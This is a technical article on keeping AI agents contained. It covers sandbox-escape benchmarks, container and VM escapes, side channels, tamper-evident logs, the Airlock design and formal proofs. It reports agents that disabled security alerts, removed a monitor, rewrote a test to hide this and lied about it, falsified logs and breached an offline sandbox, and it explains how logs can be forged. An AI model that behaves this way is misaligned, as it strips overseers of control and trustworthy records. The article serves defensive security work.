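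The size of the improvement is less clear. Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5's success rate as 49% in the main results but as 56% "of samples" in the update, without explaining the difference. They compare the 56% with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is the share of tasks solved at least once. The 56% may also be a share of tasks, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%. If so, the success rate rose from 56% to 100% of tasks, or from 49% to 84% of runs. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the improvement took less than five months. Part of it may come from the larger budget rather than the better model.

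In the early tests, each model had about 25 runs at the two hardest levels, and none succeeded. That apparent margin of safety disappeared with the next generation of models, and anyone who had based a containment policy on it would have had a few months to replace the policy.

### Four ways out that nobody had planned

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four ways to reach the flag without using the intended weakness. In two cases, a model logged in to the surrounding virtual machine over the network, using default credentials that anyone can look up. This would have worked even if the container had no flaws. One of these models remembered a publicly known key and where to find it.

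In the other two cases, the model exploited a different known flaw in the same kernel. The researchers had chosen old kernels because they contained particular flaws, but old kernels contain many others. One model solved a level 5 task with a flaw that the benchmark uses in a level 3 task. A sandbox is only as hard to escape as its easiest flaw, so the difficulty of one exploit is a poor measure of the sandbox's strength.

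The researchers closed all four routes and began checking the transcripts of successful runs for others. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the early results, treats the unintended routes as a sign that gaps appear easily even when a security-conscious team builds the containers. The default credentials matter especially because they were in the outer layer, which was supposed to contain a model after it escaped.

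### What the benchmark leaves open

Every task contains a documented flaw, and the researchers verified that each task could be solved. A success rate of 84% is therefore the chance of finding and using a documented flaw that is certain to be there. The chance of escaping a patched and carefully configured container also depends on how often such a container has a flaw and whether the model can find a new one. AISI reports that every escape in the early tests used a previously disclosed flaw.

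The benchmark's conditions also favoured the attacker because nothing monitored the runs or tried to stop them. The models could try every possible weakness without hiding, whereas such a noisy search might trigger an alert within minutes in a well-run company.

Other conditions made the test easier for the defender. The agents were simple programs without web search or lasting memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect that better agents could do more. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the hypervisor, hardware side channels and attempts to persuade the people running the test. It can show that a container with a known flaw won't hold a capable model, which is a good reason to move to virtual machines, but not whether the virtual machines will hold.

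### The July report of an escape from a virtual machine

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could escape from a virtual machine. The details show a different kind of failure from the one suggested by typical headlines, such as SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes an attack by the security company Accomplish AI. Cowork ran the model's code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent exploited a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights there. It then found a writable connection to the Mac's file system that the designers had meant only for the virtual machine's administrator.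 This let it read and write files far outside the chosen folder, including login keys and cloud credentials.

The boundary between guest and host worked as built, and this account involves no flaw in the hypervisor. But the boundary was built with a way through it, and the guest's kernel was relied on to control access. The Linux flaw was no longer a zero-day when Accomplish AI published its findings on July 23, because Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June, according to the text of SC Media UK's article.

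Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* had described the design differently, stating that only the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder on the host were visible to the virtual machine. Both accounts could be true if the connection covered the whole disk and software inside the guest hid the rest from ordinary users. Anthropic also writes that only two of the six main protections in Cowork's virtual machine would survive if the agent gained administrator rights there. The guest's kernel enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal.

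This suggests a check for any virtual machine. Its builders should list every limit on the model's code, assume the model already has administrator rights in the guest, and cross out each limit the model could then remove. Only the remaining limits count as part of the boundary. Cowork's restriction to one folder would apparently have been crossed out.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix, but the next version ran code in the cloud by default. People who run the agent locally remain exposed unless they change their settings. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been at risk.

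The same check applies to one of Anthropic's fixes. In an earlier incident, a malicious file got Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's service. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own access token. But the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, because software outside it can't tell where a request came from. A model with administrator rights in the virtual machine could probably interfere with the proxy.

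### Attacks on the hypervisor

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) adds direct evidence about the hypervisor. It describes a test the security company ran in August, in which an employee had GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model available to the company in preview, try to escape from a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The host ran KVM with QEMU, a large and widely used program that imitates a computer's devices.

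Trail of Bits counts three escapes, though only two clearly qualify. In the first attempt, the agent wrote its own exploit for a KVM flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. The exploit crashed the host before the agent could read the file. The tester then installed every update available for the host's version of Linux.

Next the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. It combined a known flaw with another that the library's developers had fixed without labelling the fix as security-related. The Linux distribution was still shipping a version with both flaws. A defender who installs security updates would have had no warning about the second flaw. An agent can find such flaws by reading the public history of changes to the code.

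For the last attempt, the tester built QEMU and libslirp from their newest source code and left out features the machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and found several previously unknown flaws. It escaped by combining three of them with a fourth flaw that the Linux developers had fixed but the distribution hadn't. The flaws were in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. The tester says that apart from minimal prompting, the main human contribution was restarting the computer when it froze.

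This is one tester's report about one computer, and the setup helped the agent. Because the tester expected crashes, the agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine. It could therefore learn about the host's software more easily than an agent confined to the virtual machine could, and it had some opportunity to cheat. The tester accepted this because the final exploit could be checked afterwards. Still, the new flaws would be real wherever the agent ran, and Trail of Bits has reported the unpatched ones to the developers.

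Januscape, the KVM flaw from the first attempt, had been in KVM for 16 years before its disclosure on July 7, and no attacks using it were known, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that it let an untrusted guest gain full control of the host on both AMD and Intel processors. The size of Google's reward, $250,000, suggests that such flaws have been rare and valuable. Cloud companies depend on KVM to keep customers apart, so experts scrutinized it far more in those years than they will ever scrutinize most agent software, and the flaw still stayed hidden.

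Some of the results favour the defender. Trail of Bits found that ordinary precautions stopped two further attacks. One needed a display, which the tester had turned off, and host rules limiting which files a service could use blocked the other. The agent also attacked Firecracker and did not escape, although it froze the machine through Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest source code. The tester thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time but calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

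One failed attempt on Firecracker fits the explanation that less reachable code means fewer flaws to exploit, but it can't establish that Firecracker is safe. Firecracker emulates far fewer devices than QEMU. It still depends on KVM, so a suitable flaw there could defeat Firecracker and every other system built on KVM. A designer could go further by looking for a much smaller kernel, such as seL4, which has a machine-checked proof.

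Anthropic's experience with ordinary use is more reassuring. It runs code from its chat product in gVisor and has used full virtual machines for Cowork. It reports that both have been dependable, while the network filter it built itself failed. This is plausible, because engineers have had years to harden widely used isolation software. But Anthropic was describing the incidents it had seen, and most agents in its products weren't spending 12 hours looking for a flaw in the hypervisor.

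### Side channels in the hardware

All these escapes needed a flaw in software or a mistake in its settings. A *hardware side channel* can leak data even when the software is correct. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, which hold recently used data. One program can time its own memory accesses to infer what another has left in the cache, and can sometimes recover a secret key this way. Unlike Lampson's covert channels, a side channel doesn't need a cooperating sender.

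The best-known attacks, such as Spectre, exploit processors that predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can cause wrong predictions that make the processor access secret data, then infer the data from the traces. Processor makers and kernel developers have added protections, which slow the processor somewhat and have to cover each new variant. The most reliable protection is to run the sandbox on a physical machine that holds no secrets and does no other work.

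There is little evidence yet about whether models can read a host's memory through the hardware. In Trail of Bits' test, the host's protections against such attacks were switched off. The agent noticed this and tried an attack, but the method was too unreliable to use. This is mildly encouraging, since the agent failed even under favourable conditions, but it was a single attempt by an agent that had other routes to try.

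### Choosing a boundary

Before any of these tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised against relying on containers alone because the separation provided by a shared kernel is generally too weak a security boundary, according to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance. The NCSC recommends at least hypervisor isolation, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

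The evidence from 2026 supports both parts of this advice. Containers with known flaws no longer stop the best models, and in July OpenAI's agents gained root access to the virtual machine around their containers. An ordinary virtual machine with current software did not stop GPT 5.6-Cyber, so it is only a "bare minimum". A container inside the virtual machine is still useful because it can keep the model away from parts of the guest it would need for the next step of an attack. But the two layers are not fully independent, because if the guest and the host both run Linux, one flaw in shared code may help an attacker get through both.

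For code written by a model that may be trying to escape, a better starting point is a microVM that has few devices, shares only the task's own files with the host, and runs on host software that is updated quickly. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment each time. The evidence supports time limits, since escapes in SandboxEscapeBench increased with more tokens and GPT 5.6-Cyber's hardest escape took hours. Time limits help less if the model can leave notes for its next session, as OpenAI's agents did on the package server.

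Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. When companies considered Anthropic's Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't detect what the agent was doing. That software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A monitor inside the virtual machine would record more, but a model that took over the machine could switch it off.

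## Protecting policies, monitors and logs from the model

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof. For an agent's enforcement layer, that one word covers four different properties:

- The model cannot change the policy.
- The model cannot stop the monitor.
- The model cannot alter records that already exist.
- The model cannot prevent new records.

A layer can have some of these properties without the others. If an agent adds its own server to the list of permitted addresses, the gate allows the connection, the monitor keeps running and the log is accurate, but the policy no longer restrains the agent. If the agent kills the monitor instead, the policy and the existing log entries may be untouched.

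Protecting old records from tampering and ensuring that new ones are accurate require different methods. Cryptography can make changes to an old record detectable even if an attacker later controls the machine that wrote it, but it can't make a machine under the attacker's control write a true record of what it is doing now. For new records, builders can only require that a machine the model doesn't control record any action with an outside effect before the action can proceed.

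### Why a check inside the sandbox proves nothing

A *compromise domain* is the set of components an attacker controls after compromising any one of them. If a monitor is in the same compromise domain as the model's code, a model that takes control of that code can also control what the monitor reports.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) met this problem while training a model to work in groups of up to nine agents. Each group shared a command shell with administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, so the agents could rewrite almost any file there, including the compilers and grading inputs. The trainers needed to know whether agents had replaced any of these files to earn undeserved reward.

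Comparing each tool's hash with the original's doesn't reliably detect tampering, because the program that computes the hashes is also in the sandbox. An agent that can replace a compiler can also replace the hashing program with one that prints the old hash. A second program to check the first would have the same weakness, so Zarov and colleagues call the approach circular. Uploading a clean checker each time doesn't help either, because the agent controls the shell that starts the checker and can restore the original files while the checker runs.

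They adopted four rules instead:

1. Reference answers stay on a server outside the sandbox, and hidden tests enter only when the server grades a submission.
2. If a task requires a program written from scratch, the environment checks the source and the build before the program runs.
3. The outside server judges whether anyone has replaced the tools or the graded inputs.
4. A proxy and network rules outside the sandbox control its connections.

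For the third rule, the server fetches a list of files and when each last changed, and compares it with a list from before the agents started. Linux records both a modification time and a change time for each file. An agent can reset the modification time, but resetting the change time would require permission to set the clock, which the sandbox withholds. The server repeats the comparison after grading and before it gives credit.

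This check still depends partly on the sandbox, because the program that lists the files runs there. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the check would detect a naive replacement of one tool but not a coordinated replacement of several. They haven't seen agents do this, and searching the log outside the sandbox, which records every command, would reveal it.

The fourth rule also has to cover policy changes. Many tasks need wider network access during setup than the agents should have. The proxy therefore switches to the stricter policy before the agents' first command and closes every connection it opened under the old one. Otherwise an agent could keep using a connection that the new policy forbids.

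### How a log can reveal tampering

A log that reveals changes without preventing them is *tamper-evident*. Designers can build one in three steps.

A *hash chain* can reveal changes to a log. Let mᵢ be the text of entry i, and let H be a cryptographic hash function. The machine stores the value hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ) with each entry, starting from a fixed h₀. Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so changing an entry changes its hash and every later hash. But H is public, so an attacker who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all of these hashes. The change can then be detected only by someone who has kept a correct copy of one of the original hashes, from that entry or later, elsewhere.

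Secret keys make this harder. The machine adds to each entry a *message authentication code*, a tag tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ) that only someone with the key kᵢ can compute. If the key never changed, an attacker who took over the machine would find it and could recompute every tag. In *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee therefore proposed that the machine regularly compute a new key from the current one and erase the old one. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), combined this with a hash chain and replaced the key after every entry.

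The new key is kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ), where F is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A verifier on another machine keeps k₁, computes the later keys from it and checks each tag. An attacker who finds k₃ can compute k₄ and every key after it, but not k₁ or k₂. This works only if the machine really erases the old keys. A backup or virtual machine snapshot may still contain them.

The last step is *anchoring*. The machine regularly sends its latest hash to a place the attacker doesn't control, such as a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. This fixes what the log contained, and how long it was, at that moment. If the machine also sends the entries, they survive even if the attacker deletes the local log.

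Suppose a log should contain these four entries:

1. The gate loads its policy.
2. The agent's code connects to a package registry.
3. The code takes over the logging service.
4. The code sends a login key to an outside server.

The attacker gains control before the machine has finished entry 3, so the key in memory is k₃. In the most protected version, the machine has already anchored h₂.

| Design of the log | Entries 1 and 2 | Entries 3 and 4 |
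|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | The attacker can rewrite or delete them unnoticed | The attacker can forge or omit them |
| Hash chain kept with the log | The attacker can rewrite them and recompute the hashes | The attacker can forge or omit them |
| Hash chain with replaced keys | Rewriting is detectable, but the attacker can cut entries off the end | The attacker can forge or omit them |
| The same, with h₂ anchored outside | Rewriting and cutting are both detectable | The attacker can forge or omit them |

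Cutting works because a log that ends after entry 1 looks the same as the log of a machine that stopped there. The attacker can't write a different entry 2, because that would need k₂. After anchoring, a verifier knows that entry 2 existed and would notice its absence.

None of this protects entries 3 and 4. A careful attacker would leave the first two entries alone and use k₃ and k₄ to record that the program finished normally. Every tag would then be correct. The verifier can prove that nobody has changed entries 1 and 2, but cannot tell from the log alone that the true record ends there.

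The logging service can protect entry 3 by recording the agent's request, replacing the key and anchoring the entry before anything processes the request, so that the attacker is too late to change the record. The entry may not show that the request contained an attack, but investigators will have the request itself.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs the agent and its gate in two confidential virtual machines on one computer and anchors the gate's log elsewhere. A compromise of the agent therefore does not extend to the gate, which is protected even if an attacker has taken over the host.

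The workload machine contains the agent and its tools. The Airlock machine contains the policies, the real credentials, the log and a supervisor that acts as the gate. The supervisor comes from OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents. The workload machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. Two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, connect it to the Airlock machine through memory that only these two machines can use. The processor's firmware enforces this arrangement, and neither the agent nor the host can change it while the machines run.

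When the agent opens a connection, a small program beside it passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, opens the connection itself and relays the data. It adds the real credentials only to requests for approved destinations. For files, the Airlock machine works out where a path leads, checks it against the policy and carries out the operation. The check and the operation therefore happen on the same side of the boundary, which should make it easier to keep them consistent. An agent's file rules can only narrow the rules that the Airlock machine had at startup.

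The design treats the host and everything in the workload machine, including its kernel, as untrusted. The trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware and the whole Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel. That is much more than Anderson's third requirement allows. The agent can reach the Airlock machine only through the two devices, which reduces the attack surface. But by default the Airlock machine's kernel processes the network device's traffic directly, because this is faster. A flaw in that part of the kernel could give a model control of all of the gate, the credentials and the log.

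Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees, provided the trusted parts are not compromised. The policy still applies after an agent has taken over its entire virtual machine. The agent cannot read the real credentials directly. The host cannot read or alter what passes between the two machines, or impersonate either of them. The agent cannot alter the log or prevent new entries. If the Airlock machine is compromised, only the records it has already anchored remain trustworthy.

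The log is a hash chain that records every policy the machine loads, every decision about a file, every connection the agent requests and every connection that leaves the computer. To save space, it combines all reads and writes to an open file into one record. By default, the Airlock machine anchors new records every two seconds in Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only Microsoft service. The machine signs records with one lasting key instead of replacing the key after each entry, so old records depend on the ledger for protection.

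A new encrypted web connection (HTTPS) has to wait until the ledger holds its record. File operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock machine could suppress the last few seconds of those records. Replacing keys would make it possible to detect changes to these records, but not their deletion. Each ledger entry also holds at most 8 KiB and keeps only counts and a shared fingerprint for records that don't fit. A model might be able to hide an important record among thousands of trivial ones, if it could later delete the local copy.

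The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service, or misuse of services that the policy permits. Some covert channels also remain. For example, an agent working with a malicious host could signal through the timing of its requests for certain device settings. The log doesn't include incoming traffic or what the agent computes internally.

No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale at the time, so the researchers measured speed on a small development board that imitates them in software. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each:

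| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Part spent on the agent's own computer | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | Not given |

The overall slowdown is modest because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. Work on the computer itself took 33% longer. The network device carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection between two programs in one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but when a program required every small write to reach the disk immediately, each write took 2.5 times as long. Almost all of the log's overhead came from HTTPS connections, each delayed by an average of 259 milliseconds.

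This overhead seems acceptable for most agents. The experiments tested whether the system works and how fast it is, but the argument that it is secure relies on reasoning about its design. An AI agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine in August, so someone should also test this system by letting a capable model attack it.

### What models have done to monitors and records

Abdollahi and colleagues motivate their design partly by stating that follow-up audits found agents concealing their actions "by disabling monitoring and tampering with logs", but they give no source for this. Their introduction cites OpenAI's October 23 post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, but for sandbox escapes. Two other OpenAI disclosures come closest to supporting the statement about audits, but they support a weaker claim.

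In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs or message logs to hide from the evaluator how they had obtained a flag. They misused the step that shortens a long conversation, tried to run code in the evaluator's container and printed text meant to mislead the evaluator. They stated their aim explicitly in their written reasoning. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use changed the logs that its graders or monitors received. It also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

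This is reassuring about the attempts OpenAI found, but a fully successful falsification would be the hardest to find. Investigators can also check the models' reasoning, which helps as long as that reasoning is honest and the model can't alter it.

An agent may be able to influence the verdict of a language-model monitor without altering the log, because the monitor reads text the agent wrote. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, mentions a more recent OpenAI model that tried to trick AI graders with fake notes.

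The evidence on monitoring comes from a report that OpenAI released on October 20 about two internal coding jobs. Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech article, gives the most detail. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing software that prepared evaluation tasks. Earlier, when it was searching the company's Slack chats, a researcher had told it not to send any messages. After 82 more messages in the conversation, the agent applied this instruction to the automatic alerts for OpenAI's security team. It had the recipient list emptied and the notifications switched off, although a subordinate agent had called this unsafe and advised against it.

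In the second case, which OpenAI dates to October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent had to make a developer's program follow a reference version. The reference had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the developer's program. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

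According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI found that the two agents involved had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The company is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

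Agents have disabled monitoring, others have tried to falsify records, and one agent gave a false account of what it had done to a monitor. But neither disclosure describes an agent that disabled a monitor to hide another action, and OpenAI conducted the audits itself. The statement in *Airlock* combines separate findings and treats the motive as settled.

The agents were able to disable monitoring because they had permission to edit the code or settings that connected the monitor. Smartmania explains that this is harder in OpenAI's Codex, where monitoring runs in the service that processes the model's requests, outside the agent's reach. It is easier in evaluations because OpenAI doesn't require monitoring there for weaker models. The software therefore has to be able to run without a monitor, and a strong model may find a way to use the same option.

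The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) mentions several further cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI's monitors covered the agent but not the software it launched. OpenAI now has its auto-review system block attempts to disable monitoring. This is useful, but it relies on a learned judgement to recognise each attempt. Denying the agent's account permission to change the monitor's settings would be firmer, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attempt.

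### When the record is accurate and nobody acts

During the October 3 incident, the monitor kept running and storing its results, and its records were intact, but the people who should have reacted no longer received alerts. A log prevents harm only if a person or program reads it in time and can stop the agent. The list of alert recipients, the messaging service and the stop command are therefore also part of the enforcement layer and need the same protection from the model.

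An alert can also have little effect, as OpenAI's did on June 27. In a training run on September 20, the failure came at a later point. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that an agent used a misconfigured name lookup service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The system should then have stopped the run automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

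Detection here was fast, and the agent apparently did little damage, but two hours could matter a great deal in an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. To test such a system, operators can stage a harmless violation in a real run and measure how long it takes until the agent can no longer act. If the test ended when the alert appeared, the system would have passed on September 20 despite the failure.

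US agencies have started to ask for something similar. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on October 16. Among other things, the agencies urge operators to test control measures, including with simulated attacks, before relying on them.

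A lack of alerts can mean that the agent is idle or that the monitor has stopped working. Airlock writes a "heartbeat" record to its log every ten seconds when nothing else happens, so a verifier can notice if the log has stopped. Someone outside the system still has to watch for missing records.

### Whether actions should stop when logging stops

If an agent can keep acting without a log, an adversary has good reason to break the log first. Requiring the agent to stop when logging stops removes that reason, and it is the only way to guarantee that every action is recorded. This is an example of *failing closed*, where a system refuses to continue when a protection fails.

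The opposite, *failing open*, can go unnoticed for a long time. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, the tool meant to confine the programs that agents submitted had never worked in that sandbox. Each time it failed, the grader silently ran the program with administrator rights and access to all the files.

They nevertheless decided against a rule that stops grading whenever the confinement fails. An agent that expected a bad grade could have disabled the confinement on purpose to end the session without a grade. Counting every such session as a failure would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise the model for faults it didn't cause, and Zarov and colleagues warn that such false zeros bias training. They chose to report the failure alongside the grade, which is reasonable for a secondary protection inside a sandbox but too weak for the outer boundary.

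Failing closed also causes problems outside training. An outage at the log's provider would stop every agent that depends on it, and an agent might stop halfway through moving a database. Anyone able to overload the log could also halt the work. For a coding agent these are mostly inconveniences, since a person can resume the job later. They are more serious for an agent that operates equipment which has to keep running, so its builders need to give it a safe state to fall back to.

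Waiting for the log before every action would also be slow. In Abdollahi and colleagues' most file-intensive run, the agent's machine made 236,000 file requests. Waiting for the ledger's median response time of 213 milliseconds on each request in turn would have taken about 14 hours. Recording the requests without waiting took 0.16 seconds.

*Airlock* makes only new HTTPS connections wait, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. The principle is sound, but it should probably cover more actions. A name lookup can also send data out irreversibly, and deleting a file is irreversible if there is no backup. Builders could make all irreversible actions wait for an outside record and let the rest continue for a short fixed time after the log fails.

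A rule like this is triggered when the log stops. If the model has taken over the logging service, it can use the current key to keep writing plausible entries and heartbeats, so the rule will not be triggered. The rule is therefore only as strong as the boundary between the model and the machine that writes the log.

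## What a formal proof of the enforcement layer covers

In 1967 Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told a conference that one critical part of a shared computer's operating system had to be "certified as error free for all possible inputs and timing". MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) quote him in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of military computer security, and point out that engineers can rarely test a complex system exhaustively. A *formal proof* is a mathematical argument about the program itself, so it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. A proof checked this way is the closest anyone has come to the complete analysis that Anderson demanded of a reference monitor.

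### What the theorem means

To prove something about a program, engineers need a mathematical model of the machine it runs on, a specification of what the program may do, and a list of assumptions. The proof shows that, whenever the assumptions hold, the code can do only what the specification allows on the modelled machine.

For a gate, each member of B(C) might be a request paired with the gate's answer. Suppose S permits the answer "allow" only when some rule permits the request. The proof then rules out every pair in which the gate allows a request that no rule permits, including requests that no tester would think of. This coverage is valuable against a model that can search for requests testers would miss.

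The theorem also makes other properties easier to prove, because engineers can work with the short specification instead of the long code. If nothing in B(S) lets one program write to another's memory, then nothing in B(C) does either. Confidentiality takes extra work because proving it means comparing different runs to show that an observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is.

If the real machine differs from the model, the theorem is still true but doesn't describe that machine. A theorem can also be true but useless. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called `inc` that subtracts one. If the specification requires only that the function turn one integer into another, the code is provably correct.

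### seL4 and its configurations

The best-known verified system is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Drivers and file systems run above it as ordinary programs. seL4 has about 12,000 lines of C and some assembly code, according to *The seL4 microkernel*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. *seL4 and capability kernels*, a set of unsigned notes from System Knowledge, puts the proof at about 400,000 lines, or roughly 40 for each line of verified C, and the effort at 21 person-years. These figures are rough.

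seL4's developers have proved several properties:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code does what the specification allows and nothing more.
- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

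A sandbox needs integrity above all, but the theorem holds only if somebody sets up the permissions correctly. If two programs have write access to each other, the kernel will allow those writes. For some versions of the kernel, the developers have also verified a program that sets up permissions from a written description.

The proofs also depend on the hardware and the kernel's settings. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists what the developers have proved for each combination, and these four show how much it varies:

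| Configuration | Support for virtual machines | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on one development board | No | All of the above, and the setup program |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | No | Functional correctness |

AI companies commonly run agents in virtual machines on multicore x86 servers. No verified configuration of seL4 covers that combination, and seL4's developers have found defects in both its multicore operation and its x86 virtualisation. A sandbox built on seL4 for such a server would have a small, carefully written kernel, but the proofs would not apply to it.

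### What the seL4 proofs leave out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a public list of everything the theorems depend on. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code have no proof, so the developers reviewed them by hand. The processor has to work as modelled, including its caches and its translation of memory addresses. For part of the reasoning about memory, people had to work out the necessary conditions themselves, and the proof checker can't tell whether they missed one.

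The assumption about devices matters most for an agent's sandbox. Network cards and disks often write to memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore require that such devices be absent or behave correctly. Many computers have a component that restricts where devices can write, but no verified configuration covers it, so a network card's driver may belong to the trusted computing base even though it runs outside the kernel.

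The confidentiality proof covers places in the kernel where one program could leave data for another, but not signals sent through timing. It rules out some of the channels Lampson described, but hardware side channels remain.

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. In that time they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including the start-up code. The developers are assessing their own product, but undemanding use alone would not easily explain the difference, because the verified and unverified code ran in the same systems.

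### Cedar, a proved model with tested code

Few teams can spend 21 person-years on a proof. Amazon Web Services chose a less laborious method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. An application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which allows it if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. An agent's gate could use the engine in the same way.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first wrote a model of the engine in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714. The team then proved, among other things, that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that the engine refuses by default and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks rules for errors.

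The engine that customers use is a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. Every day, the team runs it and the model on millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests, and investigates any disagreement. These tests and others found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust program accepted internet addresses containing numbers written in octal (base 8) and the model did not. Such a difference between a gate and an executor could send a connection to the wrong machine. In another case, the error was in the model rather than the Rust program.

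This testing is weaker than a proof of the Rust program because it covers only the inputs that the tests generate. Suppose the two programs disagree on one random input in a billion. At ten million inputs a day, the disagreement would take about 100 days to appear on average. But an adversary can read the published source code, look for the disagreement and submit that one input. Cedar's test generators do better than chance because they favour inputs that reach new code, but Disselkoen and colleagues still list nine bugs that the generators missed. One was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which access decisions often depend on.

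The choice was sensible at the time because Lean had few libraries and few experienced developers, and the tools for verifying Rust directly could not handle much of its standard library. *Cedar* (2024), the main paper on the Cedar language, accordingly limits its proof claims to the design and describes the Rust program separately.

Even a complete proof of the engine would not ensure that the rules do what their author intended. If a rule refers to information that a request lacks, Cedar ignores the rule. If it is a forbid rule, the engine may then allow what the author meant to block. The theorem that forbid overrides permit still holds, because the ignored rule never counted as satisfied. Cedar can check rules for this problem in advance, but that helps only if every later request has the declared format.

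### Where verified software has failed

If proofs work, bugs should be rare in verified code and occur at the usual rate outside it. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) incidentally tested this. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers and that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

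One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of its central translation steps. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in its unproved parts. In about six processor-years of testing, the proved optimisation steps showed none of the bugs found at the same stage in all the other compilers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong code.

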